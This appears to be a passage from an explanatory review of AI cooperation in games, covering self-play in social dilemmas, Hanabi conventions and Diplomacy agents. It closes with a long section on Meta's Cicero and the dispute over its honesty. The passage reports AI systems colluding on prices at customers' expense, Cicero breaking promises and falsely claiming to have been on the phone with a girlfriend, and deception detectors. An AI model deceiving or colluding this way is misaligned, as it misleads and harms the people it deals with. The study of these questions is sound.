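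1. Both copies defect and earn 1 per round, so the estimate of 5 falls towards its true value of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. After 13 rounds it drops below 4, and both copies try cooperating.
2. They now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The estimated value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 7 towards 4.375, and drops below 6 after another 8 rounds.
3. Both copies cooperate every round. The estimated value of doing so rises from 6 towards 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5, so they have no reason to stop.

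This depends on the starting estimates. If the first estimate for cooperation had been below 2.5, the copies would never have tried cooperating. Bertrand and colleagues call suitable estimates "optimistic" and show that the copies don't reach Pavlov if any one of their conditions fails.

The proof also extends to copies that occasionally choose the other action at random. These copies still learn to cooperate with high probability if the learning rate and the amount of randomness are small enough. In simulations, no runs succeeded when each copy took the other action 20 per cent of the time. Neural networks also learned the Pavlov strategy after first training against a random player, which gave them suitable starting estimates.

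### Cooperation at other people's expense

Cooperation between players isn't always good for everyone else. Two petrol stations could face the same prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating means charging a high price and defecting means undercutting the other. If they cooperate, drivers pay more, and the payoff table doesn't include the drivers' losses.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested Q-learning in a simulated market with repeated price competition. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. They sustained these prices by punishing price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returning to cooperation. The result held with different numbers of sellers, with unequal costs or demand, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

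Real markets provide some supporting evidence. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where machine-learning pricing tools spread after 2017. Profit margins rose only when several competitors used the tools. This fits algorithmic collusion, but we can't tell from margins alone what the algorithms had learned.

The ability to reward and punish a partner can harm customers in a market, even though it looks like a solution in the prisoner's dilemma. Training sellers to maximize only their total reward would make this harm worse.

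### Copies and strangers

In Bertrand and colleagues' proof, shared weights make cooperation easier to find. Without random exploration, two copies with the same table always make the same move, so they experience only mutual cooperation or mutual defection and never receive the payoff of 4 for exploiting a cooperator. With separate tables, one learner might start cooperating while the other still defected. The researchers say their proof depends on self-play, although they cite simulations in which separate learners still cooperated most of the time.

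Shared weights alone don't remove the dilemma if the copies choose their moves separately. Suppose both cooperate with probability *p* in a single round with the original payoffs. An ordinary learner calculates how its payoff changes when only its own probability changes. That rate is −1 − *p*, so it learns to defect. If the calculation changed the probability for both copies at once, the rate would be 3 − 2*p*, and they would learn to cooperate. Ordinary self-play uses the first calculation even though its update changes both copies.

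An agent could deliberately take this similarity into account. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes agents that use their own planned behaviour to predict what similar agents will do. Such agents could have reason to cooperate with a copy of themselves even in a single round, but they would have no such reason to trust an agent that reasons differently.

A policy that does well with copies of itself may do badly with other partners. Against a partner that always defects, Pavlov cooperates every second round and averages 0.5 points per round, while the defector averages 3, as much as each would get from mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat is exploited only in the first round, but both players defect from then on. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models cooperated fully with copies of themselves and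 with each other, but fell into mutual defection when paired with a smaller model that defected.

Training with varied partners should help, because agents then have to respond to what a partner does instead of assuming it is a copy of themselves. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) found that learning to respond to partners with different social preferences improved play with new partners, but only in some situations. Weis and colleagues' agents also trained with many kinds of partner, but all their fixed partners based each move on the previous round alone. People remember further back and may hold an old betrayal against a player who has since cooperated.

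## Why self-play from scratch fails with human allies

To rely on an ally, a player must predict what the ally will do. Often the prediction rests on a convention, a pattern of behaviour such as driving on the left, which works because everyone expects it, although another pattern would have worked just as well. Copies of a self-play agent share the conventions from their training, so they can rely on each other from the first move. A person, or an agent from another training run, may have learned different conventions.

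### Private codes in Hanabi

In Hanabi, a hint names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in another player's hand. Players can agree that a hint also means something else. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that tells the partner to play the first card from the left. The choice of blue is arbitrary, so a stranger would have no reason to guess this meaning.

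In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents by self-play, using four network designs with three random starting points each. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 when paired with each other. In one mismatched pair, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". MacQueen and Wright also found clashing conventions among 30 self-play runs on a tiny version of the game.

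Hu and colleagues explain their remedy, Other-Play, with a lever game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn its payoff only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1 with a copy of itself. But strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They do better by both choosing the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can single out without agreeing beforehand.

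Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected score when the two copies use policies π₁ and π₂. Other-Play instead maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. In Hanabi it shuffles the colours, so one copy's blue may be the other's red. A code that depends on blue then fails in most training games, and the agents don't learn it.

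Hu and colleagues also tried giving agents the extra task of predicting whether each of their own cards was safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with other agents trained the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

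The prediction task alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on the literal information a hint gives about the cards.

Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent from earlier work. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. On matched decks, the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons and tied in two. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so a high score with such similar partners is weak evidence that an agent will play well with people.

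Other-Play removes only the codes that depend on arbitrary labels. One of its agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a code that survives any shuffling of the colours. Sensible conventions can also clash with each other. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that Other-Play agents tended to mark playable cards with number hints. To get an agent that relied on colours, the researchers had to add a reward of 0.25 for each colour hint.

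### Can ordinary self-play find shared conventions?

Other-Play also requires the designer to know which relabellings leave the game unchanged. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that ordinary self-play can sometimes do without this information if training rewards randomness strongly enough. They illustrate the idea with a game in which both players receive the same payoff:

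| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **b** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **c** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play normally settles on *a* or *b*, and players from runs that settled differently lose 2 when paired. But against a partner who chooses all three actions equally often, *a* and *b* each earn an average of 1/3, while *c* earns 1. A large bonus for randomness keeps both copies acting randomly for long enough to learn that *c* is better. After training, each copy always takes its most probable action.

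Forkel and colleagues proved that, in an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy. In Hanabi, a standard learning method with an unusually large bonus produced agents that played almost perfectly with agents from other runs, and it beat all earlier specialised methods. In Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make the runs agree produced extremely poor play.

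Self-play therefore need not produce clashing conventions. But although this method gives different runs compatible conventions, these may still clash with people's, which may come from habit or a strategy guide.

### DORA: superhuman with two players, isolated with seven

No-press Diplomacy has conventions too. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how players use orders as signals. A player can propose an alliance by supporting another player's unit, or a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland. Where the software accepts impossible orders, Russia can suggest that France attack England by ordering its army in St Petersburg to "support" a move from Paris to London. These meanings are not in the rules, so a program that has never seen human games has little chance of learning them.

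DORA, which Bakhtin and colleagues introduced in 2021, was the first program to learn seven-player no-press Diplomacy without human data. One of its neural networks estimates each player's expected score from a position, and another suggests orders. Each turn, DORA uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium among the suggested orders, then trains both networks on the result. It also makes small changes to promising orders, such as giving new instructions to a few neighbouring units, and keeps any change that improves the expected score. Without this step, a strong but unlikely combination of orders might never come up in training.

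In the two-player version, France versus Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it first. It scored 78 per cent on average after a correction for luck, and won all 13 games as Austria. But a program trained to exploit DORA won about 86 per cent of games against its strongest version.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested agents in seven-player games by putting one agent among six copies of another. Equally skilled players would each score 14.3 per cent on average. DipNet, a program by Paquette and colleagues, imitates human games. SearchBot adds search to networks trained on human games.

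| Single agent | Six other players | Single agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among SearchBots. It did better than average among the weaker DipNets, but less than half as well as SearchBot did against the same opponents.

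The last two rows are the best evidence that weakness alone doesn't explain these results. The two runs used the same method and should be about equally strong, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that this happens because an attack and its support must match exactly. Suppose two allies could capture a province if one attacked and the other supported. It may not matter who does which, but the attack fails if both attack, because their units block each other, or if both support, because nobody moves. Copies from one run all learn the same way to divide these roles, and a newcomer who has learned the opposite way spoils the attack.

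This is the same problem as in the two-action cooperative game at the start, repeated over many decisions. The results suggest that seven-player Diplomacy has many incompatible equilibria, although they don't prove that either run reached one exactly.

Starting from human play helps. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent from networks that had learned from human games, and it averaged 36.3 per cent among six SearchBots but only 3.2 per cent among six DORAs. The best version kept using the original human-trained network to suggest orders during training, and the researchers stopped its training early.

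A human starting point does not keep an agent humanlike, however, because the objective does not reward staying close to human play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that DORA's most probable orders matched people's 29.1 per cent of the time, compared with 37.8 per cent for the agent with the human start. The paper also cites DipNet's further training by self-play as a case where cooperation broke down.

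### Paying a price for leaving human play

Jacob and colleagues proposed an algorithm called piKL, which keeps human play in the objective. The program first learns an anchor policy, τ, by imitating human games. When it plans a move, it chooses the policy π that maximises

expected value − λ × sum over a of π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)].

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from the anchor. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as π gives more probability to actions that people rarely take. λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the anchor.

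At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot help. This means that the value of an action minus λ log[π(a)/τ(a)] must be the same for every action, which gives

π(a) proportional to τ(a) × exp(value of a / λ).

Suppose two players have an understanding that neither will enter a border province, and people in this position honour such understandings 90 per cent of the time. The program estimates that honouring it is worth 0.50 and breaking it 0.60. The odds that the program breaks it are then (0.1/0.9) × exp(0.10/λ).

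| λ | Odds of breaking to honouring | Probability of breaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.123 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.302 | 23% |
| 0.01 | about 2,450 | nearly 100% |

With a λ of 1, the program behaves almost like the people it imitates. When λ is below about 0.046, the program breaks the understanding more often than it keeps it.

The penalty keeps the program close to human habits, whatever they are, and does not separately reward keeping promises. If people usually broke such understandings, the anchor would pull the program towards breaking them. A large gain from breaking an understanding can also outweigh the penalty. If breaking were worth 0.90, a program with a λ of 0.1 would break the understanding 86 per cent of the time. An ally could therefore rely on the program when little was at stake, but much less in a decisive position.

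In no-press Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues' program with a λ of 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation, and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. Even the slight human influence from a λ of 0.001 improved on search without an anchor, by about 5 per cent in score and 6 per cent in accuracy. The method also works in Hanabi, where *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) keeps the anchor fixed throughout training to stop the policy from drifting from human conventions.

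### Diplodocus among people

Bakhtin and colleagues built this idea into self-play in 2022. Their agent Diplodocus trains much like DORA, but uses a version of piKL instead of regret matching. People differ in how closely they follow habit, so this version draws each player's λ at random from several values. Diplodocus learns to account for both conventional and more calculating players.

When choosing its own orders after the first turn, Diplodocus uses a λ of only 0.0001. In the example above, a gain of 0.001 would then be enough to make it break the understanding almost every time. The human anchor therefore does little to restrain the agent directly, and works mainly by shaping its predictions of other players' actions and how it values positions. If people retaliate after a betrayal and the anchor has learned this, the agent can lower its estimate of what it would gain by betraying them.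 If its estimates miss the retaliation, very little else stops it from betraying an ally.

Four agents played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people. The players were anonymous, and the people knew that one player was a program but not which one. Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low trained with different ranges of λ. BRBot trained to play the best response to a policy that imitates people.

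| Agent | Games | Average score | Standard error | Elo rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 3% | 32 |

DORA again did no better than an average player. Diplodocus-High's lead of 14 percentage points over DORA is 2.8 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its four-point lead over BRBot could easily be luck, and the researchers say the results do not conclusively show Diplodocus to be better than the best humans.

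A high score also doesn't show that people trusted the agent. The researchers asked three Diplomacy experts to review games without knowing which agent had played them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One thought Diplodocus-Low cooperated fairly well but seemed to "reassess alliances every turn". Another called Diplodocus-Low very weak. A third said Diplodocus-High kept proposing the same alliance after others had declined it.

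The experts' criticism of DORA was more consistent. One noticed that, as Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. Another noticed that it attacked too many players at once without accounting for them turning against it. The first expert would like to have DORA in a game, mainly because it would improve the expert's own chances of winning.

### Language models and the limits of human data

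Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, showed that a language model can learn from piKL with far less game data. They had DipNet play games and used piKL, with DipNet as the anchor, to estimate the value of each player's orders. They then fine-tuned a language model to choose orders one unit at a time, giving more weight to higher-value orders. In no-press games against a mix of programs, DipLLM averaged 23.0 per cent, compared with 20.8 per cent for Cicero, which combines piKL with conversation, and 5.7 per cent for DORA. None of the three used search. DipLLM needed an estimated 1.5 per cent of Cicero's training data.

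This supports the use of a human anchor, but all the opponents were programs, so the scores don't measure how well DipLLM would cooperate with people. The anchor didn't prevent deception. In one game, DipLLM used English armies to tie down French units while its fleets attacked a poorly defended sea area.

Self-play needs less human guidance when a computer can check the result. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one language model both to insert bugs into real software and to repair them. Tests defined each bug and determined whether a repair worked. The model improved by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two benchmarks of real programming problems, and outperformed a version trained on problem descriptions and tests from people. A repair that passes the tests is correct by that standard even if nobody expected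 it, but a Hanabi hint is useful only if the partner understands it. Wei and colleagues left written bug reports out of the self-play because the quality of free text is hard to score automatically. Their model could still solve problems described in ordinary language, but it had learned language before self-play began.

But learning from human text doesn't guarantee shared conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested language models on a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. Together they gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light, which uses no points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. If they have no agreed code and Bob guesses at random, using the light earns an average of 0 points, while showing the animal guarantees 5.

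Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", and both described their choice as the usual or natural one. Pairs of different models generally scored well below 5. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose the safe option. Newer models have not consistently improved, since GPT-5.6 Sol showed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2. The models did worse when told that their partner was a copy of themselves. GPT-5.2 then showed the animal only about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent, and otherwise turned on the light, whichever animal it saw.

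Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models the same written rule to avoid any plan that relied on an arbitrary convention. The models now consistently showed the animal. The rule reduced coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in games where the players could have established a convention during play, the rule made them keep choosing the safe option.

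## Cicero's honesty: how it was built and what the records show

Meta's program Cicero was the first to reach human-level play in full-press Diplomacy, where players can put their plans and promises into words. It combines piKL, the planning method that penalises departures from human play, with a language model. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park and colleagues read the records of its games and called it "an expert liar". Part of the disagreement comes from Cicero's design, which ties each message to its current plan but lets it change the plan afterwards.

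### From a plan to a message

In one of Bakhtin and colleagues' illustrations, England suggests that it and France both try to enter the English Channel, so that they block each other. France replies that it needs to move to the Mid-Atlantic to guard against Italy. If Cicero is playing England, it answers as follows:

1. It predicts every player's orders. A model trained on human games estimates what people would do given the board and the conversation, and piKL shifts these estimates towards orders that would benefit each player.
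2. It chooses its own orders for the turn, which here include moving from London to the North Sea.
3. It chooses orders for France to go with them. From those that France is reasonably likely to give, it picks the ones that are best for Cicero. The two players' orders together form the "intent".
4. The language model drafts messages that fit the intent, such as "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."
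5. Filters discard unsuitable drafts, and Cicero sends one of the rest.

Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message. At the end of the turn, it plays the orders it chose last.

Cicero does not classify other players' messages as true or false, but the planning in the first step protects it from some lies. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a test position. A model that only imitated people gave a 94 per cent chance that England would send an army to Norway. After Russia thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, the model gave Belgium an 85 per cent chance. Cicero's planning avoids this mistake because it also takes into account whether going to Belgium would be good for England.

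The table describes the three main filters.

| Filter | What it removes | How often it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Drafts that any of 16 classifiers flags as a likely mistake | Removed 53% of drafts in games with people |
| Intent | Drafts that make Cicero's intended orders look less likely | Removed 19% of drafts in games with people |
| Value | The three worst of eight drafts, judged by their effect on Cicero's expected score | Set to apply about 15% of the time |

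The intent filter is the main check on honesty during play. On a test set, it caught 65 per cent of the messages that contradicted the intent.

### Matching words to moves

The language model learned from 12.9 million messages in about 40,000 human games. These records include the orders people gave but not what they were planning when they wrote each message. If the developers had trained the model to write messages based on the final orders, every player who promised support and then attacked would have taught it to promise support when planning an attack.

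Cicero's developers therefore trained another model to label each message with the orders it implied. To help this model learn from honest players, they estimated how likely each turn was to be followed by a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They removed the 5 per cent of turns with the highest scores and called the rest the "truthful" subset. When labelling a message, they also hid everything sent later and added an invented exchange in which both players confirmed their orders. On 194 test messages, the labels included the orders described in the message 97 per cent of the time. The figure was 93 per cent without the truthful subset and 77 per cent without any of the improvements.

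The language model still learned from the full set of messages, including the lies. But if a player promised to support an attack on Belgium while secretly planning something else, the label would normally be "support", so the model learned from the lie how to describe a genuine plan to give support. This training taught the model to match its words to the moves it was given, and its honesty therefore depended on being given Cicero's real plan during play.

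Two expert players on the development team reviewed unfiltered messages written for 126 positions. They judged 93 per cent of the messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83 per cent for a model that did not receive intents.

### Self-play without conversation

Cicero learned the value of each position through self-play. Simulating the conversations would have taken an extremely large amount of computation, so the copies played without them. Instead, the developers used an anchor policy that covered all seven players' orders jointly. In human games, one player's attack often matches another's support because the two have talked, and the anchor policy preserves such patterns even though it contains no messages.

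Cicero's copies exchanged no messages during self-play, so training could not reward them for lying. The language model learned only to predict human messages, and game results did not change it. Cao and colleagues' bargaining agents, by contrast, learned what to say from their payoffs. Cicero's training therefore provides no evidence that an agent free to learn its own messages would find honesty the best way to win.

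Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked on Cicero, told Vice that it "performs better when it doesn't lie", but the published simulations do not establish this. Against six agents that imitated people, Cicero scored 32.0 per cent on average, and a version without intents or filters scored 35.5 per cent. That version sent more messages, and the imitators responded much more to the number of messages than to their content. Against six copies of Cicero, removing the intents and filters made no measurable difference. Brown and colleagues warn that the imitators may be a poor test of dialogue, and people might well punish a liar even though these programs did not.

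### What the value filter leaves unsaid

The value filter makes Cicero slightly more likely to send messages that help it win. For each draft, it predicts how the recipient would respond and calculates Cicero's expected score if Cicero carries out its current plan. If the expected scores differ enough, the filter removes the worst three drafts and picks one of the remaining five at random.

Suppose Cicero plans to attack Germany from Burgundy. A draft message that mentions the army in Burgundy would prompt Germany to defend, so the filter would probably remove it. A friendly question about Russia would pass because it doesn't contradict Cicero's plan, but Germany may take the friendliness as a sign of peace.

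Bakhtin and colleagues introduced the filter because Cicero could help its enemies by speaking openly about its plans. Goff said Cicero learned not to volunteer information but would usually answer honestly if asked. He also said its performance did not suffer when it openly told players it was attacking them. The filter gives Cicero a much weaker incentive to mislead than training the language model to win would, because it does not search for the most effective message.

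### Results in an online league

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five-minute negotiation rounds. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. It ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games.

Conversation seems to have helped Cicero coordinate. Brown and colleagues counted attacks in which Cicero and another player successfully matched a supporting order to the move it supported. Cicero's final orders produced 2.6 such matches per game, while the orders it had planned before anyone spoke would have produced 2.1. The human players had 3.5. These counts and the scores show that Cicero played well with people, but they don't measure how often it told the truth.

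### How an honest message becomes a broken promise

When Cicero chooses its own orders, it picks those with the highest value of

expected score + λ × log(probability under the anchor policy),

where λ is 0.003 and the expected score runs from 0 to 1. The anchor takes the conversation into account. If Cicero has promised support, and people who make such promises usually keep them, the promised orders get a high probability. This is the only way a past promise affects the choice, since no rule or separate term makes it binding.

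Suppose the anchor favours keeping the promise by nine to one. This adds 0.003 × log 9, or about 0.0066, to the value of keeping it. Cicero will break the promise if doing so raises its expected score by more than that.

| Anchor's odds in favour of keeping the promise | Gain in expected score needed to break it |
|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 0.0066 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.0138 |
| 999 to 1 | 0.0207 |

Even the largest of these gains is only about a seventh of an average player's expected score, which is about 0.143. The calculation is illustrative, and the developers made the anchor ten times as strong on the first turn. But it shows that a small advantage can be enough for Cicero to break a sincere promise. If Cicero agrees to support England and a later message from Germany reveals a slightly better move, Cicero can make that move without telling England.

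Cicero also takes little account of how a betrayal will hurt it later. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it did not model how its messages might affect relationships over the rest of the game. Its estimates of a position's value reflect the moves people tend to make, which may include some retaliation, but self-play included no conversations with angry former allies.

Promises about later turns were even less reliable. Cicero planned only its orders for the current turn, and an imitation model filled in the rest of the intent. If Cicero told a player it would help them next year, the message reflected what a person might do then, not anything Cicero had planned.

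The need for fast replies could also make Cicero's messages inconsistent. A separate machine handled each of the six conversations, and another chose the orders. Each conversation's machine restarted its work only when the other player in that conversation wrote, so it could send a message based on a plan that another conversation had already changed.

Some contradictions were plain mistakes. In a test game, Cicero asked Italy to move an army into Venice, then said it was "not a fan" of the move. Italy, played by one of the developers, pointed out that Cicero had suggested it.

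### The dispute over the transcripts

*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, another of the developers, as writing that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab". The team, posting on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, similarly said that Cicero might change its planned moves but "does not intentionally lie".

Park and colleagues dispute Cicero's honesty with examples from the transcripts. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany on an attack in the North Sea. After that, it promised England support there and then told Germany that England believed the promise. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero could not have just changed its mind, because it made the promise after planning the betrayal.

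They also describe two broken agreements. Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. That reply is weak evidence of the real reason, because the language model received intents that listed moves but not the reasons for choosing them.

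Meta's team could accept the two broken agreements as changes of plan. The North Sea case is harder to explain. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the dispute, points out that every message could technically have matched Cicero's intent when it was sent, if the intent kept switching between messages. The essay calls this an absurd standard of honesty. People expect an intention to last longer than a few messages and expect a warning if it changes.

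Cicero's design suggests another possible explanation. The language model received all six of Cicero's conversations, and it was trained on messages from people who conspire against each other. After a plot with Germany, the most humanlike message to England might be a reassuring promise. If that promise contradicted Cicero's plan and the intent filter missed it, the message was a lie, even though no part of the program had planned the whole scheme.

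The transcript alone is not enough to decide between these explanations, but a record of Cicero's intent when it sent each message would be. If Cicero intended to support England, the promise was sincere but short-lived, and if it intended to let Germany attack, the promise was a lie. England was misled in either case. Even a lie would not support Park and colleagues' claim that Cicero built a false alliance as part of a longer plan, because Cicero's planning covered only the current turn.

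In Park and colleagues' last example, Cicero's computers failed for ten minutes, and when another player asked where it had been, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Intents cover only moves, so they could not prevent this answer. The developers knew that the model invented details about its personal life, and they had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce such inventions. Cicero probably had no information about the failure that its answer could contradict, but the answer was false and supported the impression that it was human.

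The developers also chose not to tell players in the league which opponent was a program, partly to test whether it could pass as human. A truthful answer to some questions would have ended that test. The developers told everyone afterwards and asked for consent before publishing the conversations.

The transcripts refute the claim that Cicero never misled anyone, but they cannot show how often it did, because Park and colleagues selected their examples from thousands of messages and did not count the promises Cicero kept.

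### Counting broken commitments

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to count lies. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. The human players knew that some opponents were programs. They marked their own lies and any message they received that they thought was a lie.

A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, or 83 per cent. Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 59 per cent of the games if all the players had been equally good.

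The researchers looked for broken commitments by training a program to extract the moves that players agreed to in their messages, then comparing those moves with the players' final orders. They counted a persuasion attempt as successful if the recipient adopted a suggested move that was not in the recipient's original plan.

| Measure | Cicero to humans | Humans to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged as broken commitments | 0.76% | 1.5% |
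| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

The rates in the first row are shares of all messages, including greetings and vague expressions of goodwill, so a player who writes a lot without promising anything will have a low rate. Cicero's rate is half the human rate, but it also sent almost twice as many messages per player as people did. If we count broken commitments to all recipients, the researchers' figures come to about 1.3 per game for each copy of Cicero and 1.4 for each person. A better measure would divide broken commitments by the number of commitments made, which the researchers do not report.

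The detector also made many mistakes. In a sample of about 4,800 messages, an expert found 28 broken commitments. The detector found 20 of them (a recall of 0.71) but also flagged 19 other messages, so about half of its alarms were false (a precision of 0.51). These errors would matter less if they were equally common for Cicero and for people, but 28 cases are too few to check this.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would not measure lying, because it would count sincere promises that players later dropped and miss false offers of an alliance that mentioned no particular move. In four of the games, an expert identified 16 deceptive messages from human players, but the senders had marked only three of them as lies.

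The players' suspicions are even weaker evidence of how often Cicero lied. Of the 162 messages from other people that players suspected, only five were deliberate lies, and players missed most of the 45 lies that people told each other. They could also usually tell which opponents were programs, so they may have suspected Cicero because it was a program or because it contradicted itself. Their suspicions still show that Cicero had trouble gaining trust, whatever its intentions.

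People were also less honest with Cicero than with each other. They marked 273 of their messages to it (5.3 per cent) as lies, compared with 2.0 per cent of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players did not expect Cicero to hold a grudge. That expectation fits Cicero's design, which has no rule for punishing a player who breaks a promise.

### How much the talking mattered

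The same researchers ran 180 games between copies of Cicero to test whether its success depended on its messages. In each game, four copies were silent and three could communicate. The three used ordinary language, only messages about moves, or random messages from old human games.

Messages about moves produced the best result, but they added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6), so a favourable starting position made about 14 times as much difference as meaningful conversation.

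Jonathan May, one of the researchers, went further in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), calling Cicero's messages "garbage" and saying they did not reflect what it was doing. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it measured how copies of Cicero responded to each other. Brown and colleagues had already found that talking more to copies of Cicero made almost no difference. People may respond differently, and the increase in matched attacks in the online league suggests that some messages helped Cicero work with them.

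The results still make Cicero's victories weaker evidence that honesty helps a player win. If Cicero won mainly through its choice of moves, it might have won even if it had lied more or less often. Researchers could test this by having people play with versions of Cicero that differ only in their rules for keeping promises, then measuring each version's scores and people's willingness to ally with it again.

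### Using Cicero's values to detect deceptive offers

Cicero's estimates of what each position is worth can also help people decide whether to trust an offer. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used them to build a detector for offers that sound too good to be true. The detector extracts the proposed moves from a message and compares what would happen if the players followed the proposal or departed from it.

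Suppose Austria asks Italy for support and promises something in return. The detector calculates three quantities, shown here with invented figures.

| Quantity | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | Italy's expected score if it accepts instead of following its own plan, assuming Austria keeps its word | 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04 |
| Switch | Italy's expected score after accepting, if Austria keeps its word instead of betraying Italy | 0.24 − 0.13 = 0.11 |
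| Edge | Austria's expected score when it follows its own plan, if Italy accepts instead of refusing | 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08 |

In this example, the offer looks attractive to Italy, a betrayal would hurt Italy badly, and Austria would gain from tricking it. A neural network uses these three values and the message's wording to determine whether to flag the message.

The researchers trained and tested the detector on games from *It Takes Two to Lie*, a 2020 study in which human players marked their own lies. Of 1,000 test messages, 80 were lies. The detector caught 19 of them and flagged only one honest message, for a precision of 0.950 and a recall of 0.238. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught more than half of the lies but flagged 45.5 per cent of all messages, and fewer than one in ten of the messages it flagged were lies. Larger, newer models might do better.

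Wongkamjan and colleagues wanted to catch as many lies as possible, but their detector missed about three-quarters of them. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no specific proposal that it could evaluate. When the researchers corrected the extracted moves by hand, the share of lies it caught rose only to 30%.

The researchers also ran the detector on messages from Meta's much larger collection of games, and it flagged 1.4 per cent of the messages. Human reviewers compared the flagged promises with the senders' final orders and judged 72.7 per cent of the flags correct. This check has the same limitation as the earlier count of broken commitments. The researchers have not yet tested whether warnings help people during a game.

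The detector's one false alarm in the first test came from an offer by Germany to Russia. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its word. Cicero's values can estimate how much a player would gain from breaking a promise, but some players keep their promises anyway.

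## Language models as players: lies, promises and alliances

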